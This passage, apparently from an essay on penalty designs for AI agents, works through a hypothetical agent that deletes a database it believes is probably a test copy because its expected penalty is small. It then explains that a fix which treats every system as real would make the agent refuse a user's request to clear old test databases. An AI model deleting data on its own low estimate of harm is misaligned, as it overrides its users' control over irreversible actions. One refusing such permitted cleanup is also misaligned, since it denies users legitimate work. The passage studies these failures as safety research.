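An agent's doubts about whether a database is real matter because the penalty depends on the agent's own predictions. Suppose deleting the database has a penalty of 1,000 if it is real and 0 if it is a test copy. An agent that is 99.9% sure the database is a test copy calculates an expected penalty of 1. If deleting the database gains 2 points on the task and the penalty has a weight of 1, the agent deletes it.

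Designers could instead have the agent calculate the penalty as if every system it can reach were real. The penalty would then be 1,000 whatever the agent believed. Like the second family of proposals, this uses a false supposition, but ignoring the possibility that a system is a test copy is less dangerous, because deleting a genuine test copy harms nobody. However, the agent would sometimes be too cautious. If a user asked it to clear out old test databases, it would treat each one as live data and might refuse.
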